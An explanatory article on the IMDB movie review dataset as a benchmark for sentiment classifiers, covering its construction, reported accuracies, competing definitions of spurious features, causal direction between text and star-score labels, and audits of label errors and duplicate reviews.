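# The IMDB movie review dataset as a test of sentiment classifiers and their robustness

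## What the IMDB dataset contains and why researchers use it

The IMDB dataset is a collection of 50,000 English-language film reviews from the website IMDb (the Internet Movie Database), half labeled "positive" and half "negative". A group at Stanford University released it in 2011, and it has become one of the most common datasets for training and testing programs that detect opinion in text. Researchers use it to measure how often these programs label reviews correctly. They also use it to study what the programs base their labels on, and in particular whether they rely on details, such as a director's name, that don't express the reviewer's opinion.

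The task is binary sentiment classification, in which a program called a classifier labels a review "positive" or "negative" based on its text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels on a set of reviews. The experimenter then runs the classifier on a separate set of reviews, the test set, and reports its accuracy, the share of reviews it labels correctly. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

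### Construction and labels

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) built the dataset to test a method they propose in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. The method represents words as lists of numbers, so that words of similar sentiment get similar lists. The standard collection for comparing such methods held only 2,000 reviews, so they gathered 50,000, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The README file of the release, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, lists a further 50,000 reviews without labels, for methods that learn from raw text.

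The labels in the IMDB dataset come from the scores, from 1 to 10, that reviewers gave the films. Maas and colleagues labeled reviews with a score of 4 or below as negative and those with 7 or above as positive, and left out reviews with a 5 or a 6. Nobody read the reviews to label them, so where the text and the score disagree, the label follows the score. This is one source of the label errors that auditors later found. Leaving out the middle scores also makes the task easier than the one a film site faces, since lukewarm reviews are the ones people would disagree about. Stanford's download page, *Large Movie Review Dataset*, describes the reviews as "highly polar", although a score of 7 is only moderately positive.

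The collection also includes no more than 30 reviews of any film, and no film appears in both the training and the test set. Maas and colleagues adopted these rules after examining the older 2,000-review collection, in which 1,299 reviews shared a film with at least one other review. Of the 406 films with several reviews, 249 had the same label on all of them. In the standard division of that data, about half of the test reviews had a match in the training set with the same film and the same label. A classifier could therefore learn to associate a character's name with the positive label and correctly classify another review of that film without considering the reviewer's opinion. Maas and colleagues kept the films separate to limit what they called "idiosyncratic word–class associations".

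Concern about misleading cues shaped the dataset from the start, which is why its training and test sets contain different films. This separation only guards against cues from words specific to a single film. Actors, directors and genres recur across films, so a name associated with good reviews in the training set will often be associated with good reviews in the test set too.

Besides text and labels, the release includes several details that matter for the experiments in later sections. Each file name contains the review's star score. For example, "200_8.txt" in the folder of positive test reviews is review number 200, with a score of 8 out of 10. Researchers can therefore check whether a classifier fails more often on the 4s and 7s than on the 1s and 10s. Some reviewers also type a score into the review itself, which is a separate problem. A separate list gives a web link for every review.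 Each link leads to the film's review page rather than the single review, because IMDb's pages changed too often to link to single reviews. Researchers can still use the links to group reviews by film and compare the labels with cast or genre.

A third file gives an expected rating for each word in the vocabulary, roughly the star score that tends to go with the word. *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* recommends it as a guide to the average polarity of a word in the dataset. It can also be used to find words that a classifier might misuse, which are those with a neutral meaning but an expected rating far from the middle. The unlabelled reviews come without their scores, but they include the reviews with middling scores, and half of them had scores above 5.

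### The Pang-Lee data and a confusion of names

Some results reported under the name "IMDB" concern not these 50,000 reviews but smaller collections that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee released with colleagues between 2002 and 2005. Skeptric's *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a walk-through of the first collection with code, traces its texts to IMDb's archive of a Usenet newsgroup, which helps explain the shared name. That collection had 1,400 reviews, and its corrected version has 1,386, with a median length of about 700 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Its makers limited the number of reviews per author, whereas Maas and colleagues limited the number per film. These collections are easily confused. For example, the survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) gives 2002 as the date of the 2,000-review collection that Maas and colleagues examined, which is from 2004.

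The 2005 data causes more trouble because it includes a set of single sentences. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, use 10,662 of these sentences and call them "IMDB movie reviews". Their study is often relevant here, but its numbers do not carry over to the IMDB dataset. A single name can be a large part of the evidence in a fifteen-word sentence, but it is a much smaller part in a review of several paragraphs with dozens of plain expressions of opinion. A name that misleads a classifier in the sentence may therefore have no effect in the review. The quickest way to tell which data a study used is by size, since Pang and Lee's sets have 2,000 or 10,662 items and the set from Maas and colleagues has 25,000 or 50,000.

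### Four kinds of classifier

A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. In the version that Wang and Culotta describe, training gives every word *w* in the vocabulary a weight θ_w. The classifier multiplies each weight by the word's count x_w, adds up the products, and converts the sum *s* into a probability of "positive" with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). "Masterpiece" gets a positive weight and "boring" a negative one. Because the weights can be read directly, Wang and Culotta could see that their classifier gave "spielberg" a positive weight and "seagal" (an actor in martial-arts films) a more negative weight than "failure". Learned weights are much more accurate than word lists chosen by intuition. When Skeptric reran the lists that two graduate students had drawn up for the 2002 collection, counting positive and negative words gave accuracies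 of 56% and 65%. Some classifiers of this type also count n-grams, which are short runs of words, so that "not good" has its own weight.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes words in order and updates a list of numbers, called its state, at every word. Learned gates control how much of the old state to keep. Word order can therefore affect the answer. The best-known LSTM classifier for the IMDB dataset is ULMFiT, introduced by Howard and Ruder (2018) in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) describes its three training stages. The network first learns to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, then does the same on the film reviews, and finally trains on the labels.

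BERT-type models replace the running state with attention. For each word, the network computes a weighted mixture of information from all the other words in the text. The model first trains on a large body of general text by predicting hidden words. The experimenter then adds a small output layer for the two labels and trains the whole network further on labelled reviews, which is called fine-tuning. RoBERTa and DistilBERT are close relatives of BERT. XLNet is instead pretrained by predicting words in varying orders. All of these models accept only a limited length of text, often 512 tokens or fewer, so the end of a long review may never reach the classifier.

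Experimenters can also use a large general-purpose language model without training it on the labels. They give the model a written instruction together with the review, and the model replies with a label. The prompt may contain a few solved examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). The model's pretraining data may still have included the IMDB dataset, which has been on the web since 2011.

### The accuracy record

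In 2011, a plain bag-of-words classifier scored 88.23%, and the best system of Maas and colleagues, which added their word vectors, improved on it by less than a point. One of their weaker baselines used features from a topic model, a method that sorts words by subject matter, and scored 67.42%. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but it doesn't prove that subject matter alone predicts the label, because topics contain some sentiment words.

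Pretraining on general text brought the large gains, with ULMFiT in 2018 and *XLNet* in 2019. The most useful comparison of recent language models comes from *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, in which Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned three BERT-type models, prompted two large language models, and scored all five on 12,500 of the test reviews. The table also includes a RoBERTa result from *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (Zhang and Arefyev, 2022).

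| Year of report | Classifier | Trained on IMDB labels | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Bag of words | yes | 88.23% | Maas and colleagues |
| 2011 | Word vectors with bag of words | yes | 88.89% | Maas and colleagues |
| 2018 | ULMFiT, two models averaged | yes | 95.4% | Howard and Ruder |
| 2019 | XLNet | yes | 96.80% | *XLNet* |
| 2022 | RoBERTa | yes | 95.79% | Zhang and Arefyev |
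| 2026 | BERT | yes | 93.43% | Valdes Gonzalez |
| 2026 | RoBERTa | yes | 94.84% | Valdes Gonzalez |
| 2026 | GPT-4o, prompted | no | 96.11–96.16% | Valdes Gonzalez |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | no | 96.45–96.48% | Valdes Gonzalez |

The rows are not strictly comparable. ULMFiT's 4.6% error rate requires two models, one of which processes the reviews backwards; a single model has an error rate of 5.2%. Some older systems also learned their text representations from the test reviews, without the labels, while others did not, so *Efficient Vector Representation for Documents through Corruption* (2017) treats these as two separate settings.

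For about three years, the highest reported accuracy on the IMDB dataset was 97.42%, a figure that is not in the table. It came from *Sentiment Classification Using Document Embeddings Trained with Cosine Similarity* (Thongtan and Phienthrakul, 2019), which used a method far simpler than BERT and trained it only on the IMDB dataset. The method represents each review with two lists of numbers, a learned summary of the document and a weighted count of its n-grams, and joins them before classifying. Zhang and Arefyev found that the evaluation had joined lists from *different* reviews with the same label. Each test item therefore combined evidence from two reviews instead of one, and the pairing depended on the label that the classifier was supposed to predict. With the lists matched correctly, accuracy falls to 93.68%, a difference of 935 reviews on the full test set. The paper's official record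 now has a second version, which reports a "competitive" 93.68%, though an older copy of the abstract still has the first figure.

Scores for prompted models vary with the model and the set-up. *Poodle* (2025) reports 92.6% and 93.7% for a language model on the two halves of a random sample of 10,000 reviews, but warns that the model might have seen the data before. The same warning applies to the higher scores of Valdes Gonzalez, whose prompt names the IMDB dataset. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by only 0.05 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.03. Gosai and colleagues report 97–98% for large language models, but this range is for "standard benchmarks" in general and is not specific to IMDB.

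Classifiers have little room left to improve on IMDB. XLNet's error rate of 3.2% comes to 800 reviews out of 25,000, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed about 440 out of 12,500. Chance differences in which reviews were tested could account for most of the gap between them, which is a third of a percentage point. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the labels, so a perfect score would not be a good sign. Stronger language models have appeared since these two, but a higher score from one of them would be weak evidence of how well it handles sentiment.

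### Why the dataset stays in use

Gosai and colleagues call IMDB the "de facto standard" for film reviews. Researchers still use it for mostly practical reasons, even though classifiers have little room left to improve on it. The dataset is free to download, and its equal split between labels makes accuracy easy to interpret, although it does not match the mix of opinions on a real site. Training is also quick. The BERT-type models of Valdes Gonzalez usually did best on held-out data within their first pass through the training set. At the prices in that study, running the whole test set would cost about 21 dollars with GPT-4o, given no examples, and about 31 cents with DistilBERT.

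For research on robustness, the texts themselves matter more. Prompts containing an IMDB review averaged 333 tokens for GPT-4o, compared with 73 for prompts containing an item from SST-2, a common dataset of single sentences and phrases. The reviews are long enough that an experimenter can insert a sentence, swap the names or replace a dozen words and the text still reads as a review. Anyone who reads English can judge whether the reviewer liked the film, so researchers could hire crowd workers to rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment, whereas doing the same with medical notes would require clinicians.

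All the scores in the table are in-distribution accuracies. The test reviews cover different films from the training reviews but come from the same website, under the same star rule and cap per film. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording, the names or the kind of text. High in-distribution accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Wang and Culotta point out that a misleading correlation in the training data usually holds in the test data too, so relying on it does not lower test accuracy.

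This problem can have almost no effect on the overall score. As an invented example, suppose a director's name occurs in 200 of the 25,000 test reviews, 180 of them positive, and a classifier answers "positive" whenever the name appears. It gets 20 reviews wrong, which is 0.08% of the test set. That is less than the standard error of a 95% score on a test set this size, about 0.14 percentage points, so the score would not reveal the fault. The fault may even raise the score, if the classifier would otherwise have got some of the 180 positive reviews wrong. But if the director then makes a bad film, the classifier will misclassify every negative review that names him. Wang and Culotta expose such faults by scoring two groups of test items separately: those where the suspect word points to the right label, and those where it points to the wrong one, such as a negative sentence containing "spielberg".

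## Which features of a review count as spurious

A director's name is a clear example of a misleading cue, because replacing it with another name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. Other words that predict the label are harder to classify. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a spurious feature, and these lead to different answers for four features of film reviews: the words "great" and "horror", a director's name, and a rating such as "3/10" written in the review.

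### Changing the text and checking the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, note that standard statistical learning has no concept that separates spurious predictors from genuine ones. A training algorithm uses any feature that helps it predict the label. They therefore adopt a causal definition, in which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Such a feature correlates with the label because of confounding, meaning that a third factor influences both. For example, if people who watch horror films were harsh critics, reviews containing "horror" would be negative more often than average, although the word expresses no dislike.

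Under this definition, "horror" and the director's name are spurious, while "great" and the rating "3/10" are genuine. When Kaushik and colleagues hired people to rewrite reviews with the opposite sentiment, changing the rating was one of eight common kinds of edit. For example, "3 stars out of 10" became "8 stars out of 10".

Judging whether a single word is spurious is less reliable than it looks. Kaushik and colleagues list "horror", "romantic", "script" and "even" among the seemingly irrelevant words to which simple classifiers gave large weights, and write that the editors never changed such words. Yet "even" is among the ten words that the editors most often removed from negative reviews. It means little alone but is part of the complaint in a phrase like "not even funny".

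### The sample and the ideal task

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, compare two distributions of labelled texts: D, which produced the training data, and D*, which represents the task the researcher would ideally like the classifier to learn. They call a spurious feature an artifact and define it as one that correlates with the label in D but not in D*. Sampling from D* is usually too expensive, so they suggest imagining well-trained annotators labelling texts from the population on which the classifier will be used.

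"Great" goes with praise in any realistic population of reviews, so it is not an artifact. Whether "horror" is an artifact depends on facts outside the dataset. It is one if its link with negative labels appears only in these 50,000 reviews, but not if viewers everywhere give horror films lower scores. Under the causal definition, "horror" is spurious in both cases. The same applies to a director's name.

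Pezeshkpour and colleagues count "3/10" as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text, presumably text that does not state the label outright. This fits poorly with the annotators they imagine. Future reviews on a film site will also contain typed ratings that match the scores. The rating is an artifact only under their description of the task, and a researcher who only wants correct labels for new reviews could reasonably disagree.

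### Every predictive word as an artifact

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) go much further in *Competency Problems*, arguing that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a language-understanding task. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single word in the text. With two labels, this means p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every word x_i. They give the example of "amazing", which can appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader would not judge a film review by that word alone. On this view, all four features, including "great", are artifacts if they predict the label.

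Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to label reviews accurately benefits from using the word "amazing". They object only when researchers want to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, because the machine could score highly just by counting words.

To find such words they test whether a word's reviews depart from an even split between the labels. For a balanced binary task the statistic is

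z = (p − 0.5) / (0.5 / √n)

where n is the number of reviews that contain the word and p is the share of them that are positive. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance departure from one half.

If a word appears in 5,000 reviews and 52% of them are positive, the standard error is 0.5/√5,000, or about 0.0071, and z is 0.02/0.0071, or about 2.8. Chance alone would produce a value this high only about twice in a thousand tries, so the correlation is significant by the usual standards. But guessing "positive" whenever the word appeared would be right only 52% of the time.

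Even a small imbalance becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample, because z grows with the square root of n, the number of reviews containing the word. If 52% of those reviews are positive, z is 0.9 for a word found in 500 reviews and 5.7 for a word found in 20,000. Gardner and colleagues model the cause as a collector who discards a fraction r of the negative texts that contain the word, which makes the positive share p = 1/(2 − r). An r of about 0.08 is enough to produce a share of 52%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the imbalance and makes it easier to detect.

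Testing a whole vocabulary also produces false positives. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with a vocabulary of 28,000 words. If none of that many words had a real link to the positive label, about 65 would still reach a z of 2.8 by chance, so they used a stricter threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. The word with 52% positive reviews would fall below that threshold if it appeared in 5,000 reviews but exceed it in 16,000, and the most common words appear in more than 16,000 of the 50,000 IMDB reviews. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the analysis on 24% of SNLI, they found far fewer artifacts, although people had written the sentences in the same way.

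They also counted every appearance of a word separately. This matters little for short sentences, but a film review may use "great" six times, and those six uses are not independent evidence. Counting this way on IMDB would overstate z. A high z is good evidence that a correlation exists, but the word may still barely help a classifier. A high z also doesn't show that the correlation is spurious, since "great" would have one in any fair sample of reviews.

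Removing these correlations from film reviews is also difficult. In 2020, Gardner and a larger team made small edits to IMDB reviews to change their labels. Gardner and colleagues later compared the edited reviews with the originals and saw no clear difference in how strongly single words predicted the label. They attribute this to every edit having reversed the label, and their analysis suggests that edits should do so only about half the time.

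### Two replies to Gardner and colleagues

In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that the two correlations differ. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" to express disapproval. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also usually leaves the label unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

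Eisenstein uses an artificial grammar that generates short reviews of pizza and sushi. Praise of pizza and criticism of sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while criticism of pizza and praise of sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.2, 60% of the pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" predicts the label. But swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a given review never changes its label, a property Eisenstein calls counterfactual invariance. A classifier that relies on the correlation makes mistakes if it is later used among people who prefer sushi, because the correlation reverses.

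Conversely, a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose a dataset contains four sentences in equal numbers, with "it was great" and "it wasn't awful" labelled positive, and "it was awful" and "it wasn't great" labelled negative. "Great" appears equally often under both labels, so its z is zero, yet replacing it with "awful" always reverses the label. Real reviews would satisfy the condition of Gardner and colleagues only if negated and plain statements were balanced in this way, which is very unlikely.

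Correlation with the label is therefore necessary for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, but not sufficient. Eisenstein concludes that somebody has to supply knowledge of the subject to tell which features are spurious. For film reviews, he writes that the sentiment should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the identities of the actors. Good actors may appear in better films, so their names can predict praise, but changing a name should not change the sentiment.

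Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two properties that people tend to confuse when they call a feature "spurious". The probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if another fitting word replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would give it the first text's label. They average both over the contexts in which a word might occur, and define spuriousness as 1 minus the probability of sufficiency.

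A director's name is low on both necessity and sufficiency, and Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. "Not" is often necessary, since removing it can reverse the meaning, but adding it somewhere in a review does not reliably make the review negative. It is therefore spurious under their definition, although even a perfect reader has to use it. They admit that nearly every feature is spurious if the definition is applied strictly, because context can always change a word's effect. Even a film title can carry an opinion, as when a reviewer says a film is "on a similar level as Titanic".

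This approach works less well for reviews as long as those on IMDB. Replacing "great" with "dull" changes the label of a one-sentence review but rarely that of a review several paragraphs long, and adding one "great" to a long hostile review rarely changes its label either. If words are tested one at a time, "great" therefore appears nearly as irrelevant as a director's name. The definition gives a sensible answer for long reviews only if someone changes all the expressions of opinion together. An explicit score such as "3/10" comes closer to determining the label by itself, because many readers would trust it over a few kind words.

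The table applies the five definitions to the four features. Kaushik and colleagues discuss "horror", Pezeshkpour and colleagues discuss ratings, and Joshi and colleagues discuss directors' names. Most of the other entries are inferred from the definitions.

| Definition | "great" | "horror" | Director's name | "3/10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | genuine | spurious | spurious | genuine |
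| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | genuine | depends on the wider population | depends on the wider population | artifact |
| Gardner and colleagues | artifact | artifact | artifact | artifact |
| Eisenstein | genuine | spurious | spurious | genuine |
| Joshi and colleagues | partly spurious | irrelevant | irrelevant | close to sufficient |

The choice of definition also determines which test is appropriate. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which the experimenter changes something irrelevant and the prediction should stay the same, from sensitivity tests, in which a minimal change reverses the true label and the prediction should change with it. An invariance test is appropriate for names, and a sensitivity test is appropriate for "great". A classifier that changes its prediction when "3/10" becomes "8/10" passes if the experimenter counts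 the rating as part of the opinion and fails otherwise.

### Why strong correlations are normal in sentiment data

Reviewers express approval with words such as "great", so these words would correlate with the label even in a perfect dataset. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes sentiment words as the surface form of the label itself and contrasts them with word overlap in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor", although the two conclusions use the same words. Shared words are logically independent of the answer, so relying on them is a mistake even when the classifier's answer is correct.

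This example overstates the contrast. Joshi and colleagues point out that replacing a shared word usually breaks the inference. For example, "The teacher paid the doctor" no longer follows. Overlap is therefore often necessary for an inference to hold, though never enough. Still, a strong correlation with overlap is a good reason to suspect a fault, unlike a strong correlation with "great".

The word "love" falls between these cases. Frees and Pollack (2025) report in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet* that IMDB reviews containing "love" have an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label. Sometimes the word expresses the reviewer's opinion, as in "I loved this". But it also occurs in plot summaries, in the title *Love Actually*, and in a negative review that mentions "the girl he loves" before calling the man "an awful actor". Their search also matches "beloved"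 and "thriller-lover".

Frees and Pollack then estimated how much the word "love" itself contributes. They trained a neural network both to predict sentiment and to weight the reviews to correct for other words that tend to accompany "love". They compared the network's predictions for each review with and without the word. They estimated that "love" raises the probability of a positive label by 2.9 percentage points, with a range from 2.3 to 3.4 across settings. They conclude that the 18.4% correlation is probably spurious in part.

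That conclusion is plausible, but the size of the gap is weak evidence for it. The method assumes that comparable reviews exist with and without the word, and Frees and Pollack acknowledge that long reviews violate this assumption. They tested the method on artificial effects of 25 and 50 percentage points, and the estimates from the training procedure they used for "love" were off by 20% to 28% on average. They did not test effects as small as 2.9 points.

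The word "love" may also have a small effect because it is redundant in many reviews, even if it is not misleading. Someone who loved a film will usually praise it in other words as well, and "love" adds little to the network's prediction once those words are included. The gap of about 15 points between the two figures therefore does not measure how much of the correlation is spurious.

### Opinion, score and text

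Frees and Pollack assume that the words of a review cause its label. This makes sense when an annotator reads a text and then labels it, but the IMDB labels come from the reviewers' own star scores. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use star ratings of film reviews as an example of the label causing the text. More fully, the viewer forms an opinion, which leads to both the score and the words.

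The causal direction between text and label affects what the causal definition means. If the score is already fixed, no later edit to the text can change it. Under a literal reading of the definition, every word would then be spurious, because even changing "great" to "terrible" would leave the IMDB label as it was. The definition of Kaushik and colleagues works only if "which label applies" means the judgement of someone reading the edited text. The label of a review that people have rewritten is therefore a reader's judgement, whereas the original review's label is a recorded score.

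Eisenstein suggests adapting the idea when labels cause texts by asking whether the feature would have been different if the label had been different. If the same reviewer had disliked the same film, "great" would probably have disappeared and "8/10" would have become "3/10", but "horror" and the director's name would have stayed. This test sorts the four features as Kaushik and colleagues do, without treating the label as a reader's judgement.

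But reviewers may not all work in the same order. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, describe three possibilities: a person gives a rating and then justifies it, a person describes the experience and then weighs it up to reach a rating, or an outside annotator infers the writer's rating. Only the first two are possible for the IMDB labels.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to estimate how many reviews are text first and how many are rating first. They scored the sentiment of each sentence in a review from 1 to 5. They counted the review as text first if its star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, and as rating first if it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. The second criterion comes from psychologists' finding that people's quick judgements of an experience depend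 heavily on its peak and its end. By this measure, the text came first in 56% of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 54% of 2,582 Amazon reviews and 39% of 9,696 app reviews.

The study did not test IMDB. Its method is also indirect, since nobody asked the reviewers what they had done. A person who picks the score first can easily write sentences that average out to it. The figures give reason to doubt that the same direction holds for every review, but they can't show which direction holds for a particular one.

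The causal direction between text and label also matters when trying to make a classifier ignore a feature. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier counterfactually invariant to genre if its prediction would stay the same if only the genre were different. Nobody can observe the same review written about a film of another genre, so they derive conditions that can be tested on ordinary data. If the label causes the text, predictions should not depend on genre among reviews with the same label. If the text causes the label and a confounder links label and genre, predictions should not depend on genre across all reviews.

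These conditions can conflict. Suppose that 40% of horror reviews and 60% of romance reviews are positive. A classifier that makes no mistakes will predict those same shares. It meets the condition for labels that cause texts but fails the other condition, which requires the same share of positive predictions in both genres. Forcing it to meet that condition would make it mislabel some reviews. Both conditions concern groups of reviews, so a classifier can satisfy the right one and still change its prediction for a single review when an experimenter replaces "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant".

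The way data is collected can also create a link between genre and score. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, "horror" will predict a high score in the sample even if horror films generally score badly. Maas and colleagues also selected reviews for the IMDB dataset, leaving out scores of 5 and 6 and balancing the labels, so a genre's share of positive reviews in the dataset may not match its share on the website.

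Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether using genre is a fault in a given application. A film site guessing missing star scores could reasonably let "horror" count against a film, if its users do rate horror films lower. A program meant to report what a reviewer thought of one film should ignore genre.

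## Errors, duplicates and other faults found by auditing the data

An IMDB label records the score that a reviewer gave, so it can disagree with what the reviewer wrote. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for label errors in ten widely used datasets, including the 25,000 IMDB test reviews. Other audits have looked for duplicate reviews, or for signs that a large language model's training data included the reviews. Such faults can inflate measured accuracy, hide reliance on a spurious feature, or make a sound classifier look fragile.

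### Label errors

Having several people read all 25,000 reviews would be expensive. Northcutt and colleagues instead used a classifier to pick out suspicious labels and paid people to check only those. For IMDB, the procedure had four steps:

1. They trained FastText, a simple classifier that averages learned word vectors, on the training half. They then trained it further on parts of the test half, each time predicting the labels of the reviews they had held back. Every test review thus got a probability for each label from a version of the classifier that had not trained on that review.
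2. They estimated from these probabilities how many given labels were wrong, using a method called confident learning. It treats a review labelled negative as probably positive if its probability of "positive" is at least as high as the average among reviews labelled positive, and does the same in the other direction.
3. They ranked the reviews by the probability of the given label minus the probability of the other one. Starting from the lowest, they flagged as many reviews as step 2 had estimated to be wrong, which came to 1,310, or 5.2% of the test set.
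4. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each flagged review independently. They could choose the given label, the other label, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, Northcutt and colleagues counted it as an error.

The workers upheld 585 of the flagged labels. The other 725 count as errors, an error rate of 2.90%. But a majority chose the opposite label for only 173 of these, and the workers did not agree on an answer for the remaining 552.

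Only 173 reviews, 0.69% of the test set, have labels that are wrong in the ordinary sense, because most readers see the opposite sentiment in the text. Another 552 reviews, 2.2% of the test set, don't reveal the score in their text, but their labels may be accurate. If a reviewer lists a film's faults at length and still gives it a 7, the positive label is correct, though nobody could infer it from the text with confidence. The file names contain the star scores, and Northcutt and colleagues published an index that matches their corrections to the reviews, so a researcher could check whether the disputed reviews are mostly 4s and 7s.

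The true number of errors is probably higher, since nobody checked the 23,690 reviews that the method had not flagged. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine a sample of unflagged images. The experts found faults in 16% of them, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. The rate may not rise as much for IMDB, because it has only two categories, while ImageNet has 1,000 that are easy to confuse. Still, FastText would tend to miss a wrong label that fitted the review's vocabulary, such as a positive label on a sarcastic review that was full of praise but gave the film a 2.

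### What the errors mean for comparisons

A classifier with 96.5% accuracy misclassifies 875 of the 25,000 test reviews, so the 725 disputed reviews could account for most of its errors. A classifier that always gave the label most readers would choose, and matched the star score on half of the 552 reviews where readers disagree, would misclassify 173 + 276 = 449 reviews and score 98.2%. To score much higher, it would have to get better at guessing the reviewer's star score when the text doesn't settle it.

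The disputed reviews can also determine which of two good classifiers scores higher. If one scores 96.0% and the other 95.5%, the gap is 125 reviews. The two could be equally accurate on the 24,275 undisputed reviews if the first matched the given label on 125 more of the 725 disputed ones, a difference of 17 percentage points, which is quite possible. A one-point gap would require a difference of 34 percentage points on the disputed reviews, and a two-point gap would require 69, which is hard to believe. Label errors are therefore a good reason to ignore half-point differences between classifiers above 95%, but not two-point differences.

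More capable classifiers may be better at reproducing wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on only the ImageNet pictures whose labels people had corrected. The classifier that ranked first by the original labels ranked 29th by the corrected ones, and the one that ranked last moved to first. On the whole test set, however, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking. Northcutt and colleagues did not run this comparison on IMDB.

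Robustness tests suffer less from label errors, provided that the same reviews appear before and after the change. Let *e* be the share of wrong labels and *a* the share of reviews whose sentiment the classifier gets right. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

Subtracting one such score from another cancels the first *e* and multiplies the true gap by 1 − 2*e*. Even if all 725 disputed labels were wrong, a true gap of two points would appear as 1.88 points, and one point as 0.94. Wrong labels of this sort can make a classifier look very slightly more robust, but they cannot create a gap.

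This no longer holds if a test compares original reviews, which keep their star-score labels, with rewritten reviews labelled by readers. The perfect reader in the example above would score 98.2% on the originals and close to 100% on the rewritten reviews. The difference in labelling would therefore hide a real loss of 1.8 points between the two sets.

Accuracy on the 552 undecidable reviews would also rise with reliance on spurious features. Their text does not reveal the score, so a classifier can do better than chance only by using features that correlate with the score without expressing an opinion, such as the genre or a director's name.

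### Duplicates and repeated authors

*From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026) counts 49,582 distinct texts among the 50,000 reviews, which leaves 418 exact repeats. The count does not show how many of these repeats span the training and test halves, the only kind that gives a classifier an unfair advantage.

Minish's *Benchmarks*, a page of results for the duplicate-finding program SemHash, reports that the program removed 170 of the 25,000 IMDB training reviews (0.68%) as near-duplicates of other training reviews. It also removed 205 of the 25,000 test reviews (0.82%) because they were close to a training review. In AG News, a collection of news items, it removed 18% of the test set for the same reason. SemHash converts each text into a list of numbers and removes a text if its list is too similar to another's. The default similarity threshold is 0.9.

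The training and test halves contain different films, so a text that occurs in both must come from two film pages, perhaps because someone posted one review under two related titles. SemHash may also have matched reviews that are similar but not identical, since it compares meaning rather than exact wording.

*Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) measured the benefit of such overlap on social media posts by removing from the training set every post that also occurred in the test set, retraining the classifier, and scoring it on the unchanged test set. For IMDB, a simple calculation shows that the benefit is small. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would get about 195 of the 205 overlapping reviews right anyway, so memorising all of them would add about ten correct answers, or 0.04 percentage points of accuracy.

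Multiple reviews by the same person could matter more. Maas and colleagues limited the number of reviews per film but not per reviewer, and the release does not name the reviewers. A different, larger IMDb collection suggests how concentrated authorship might be. *Domain-based Latent Personal Analysis and its use for impersonation detection* (2020) describes 1,406,000 reviews by 467,961 users. The 3,969 users with more than 30 reviews, fewer than 1% of all users, wrote about a third of the reviews.

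If the IMDB dataset has a similar mix, many reviewers will appear in both the training and test halves. A classifier could learn to associate a sign-off phrase with a generous reviewer and label that person's reviews of other films as positive. This would inflate accuracy, and testing would not reveal the problem because the test set includes the same reviewers. The size of the effect is unknown.

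### Correlations between wording and labels

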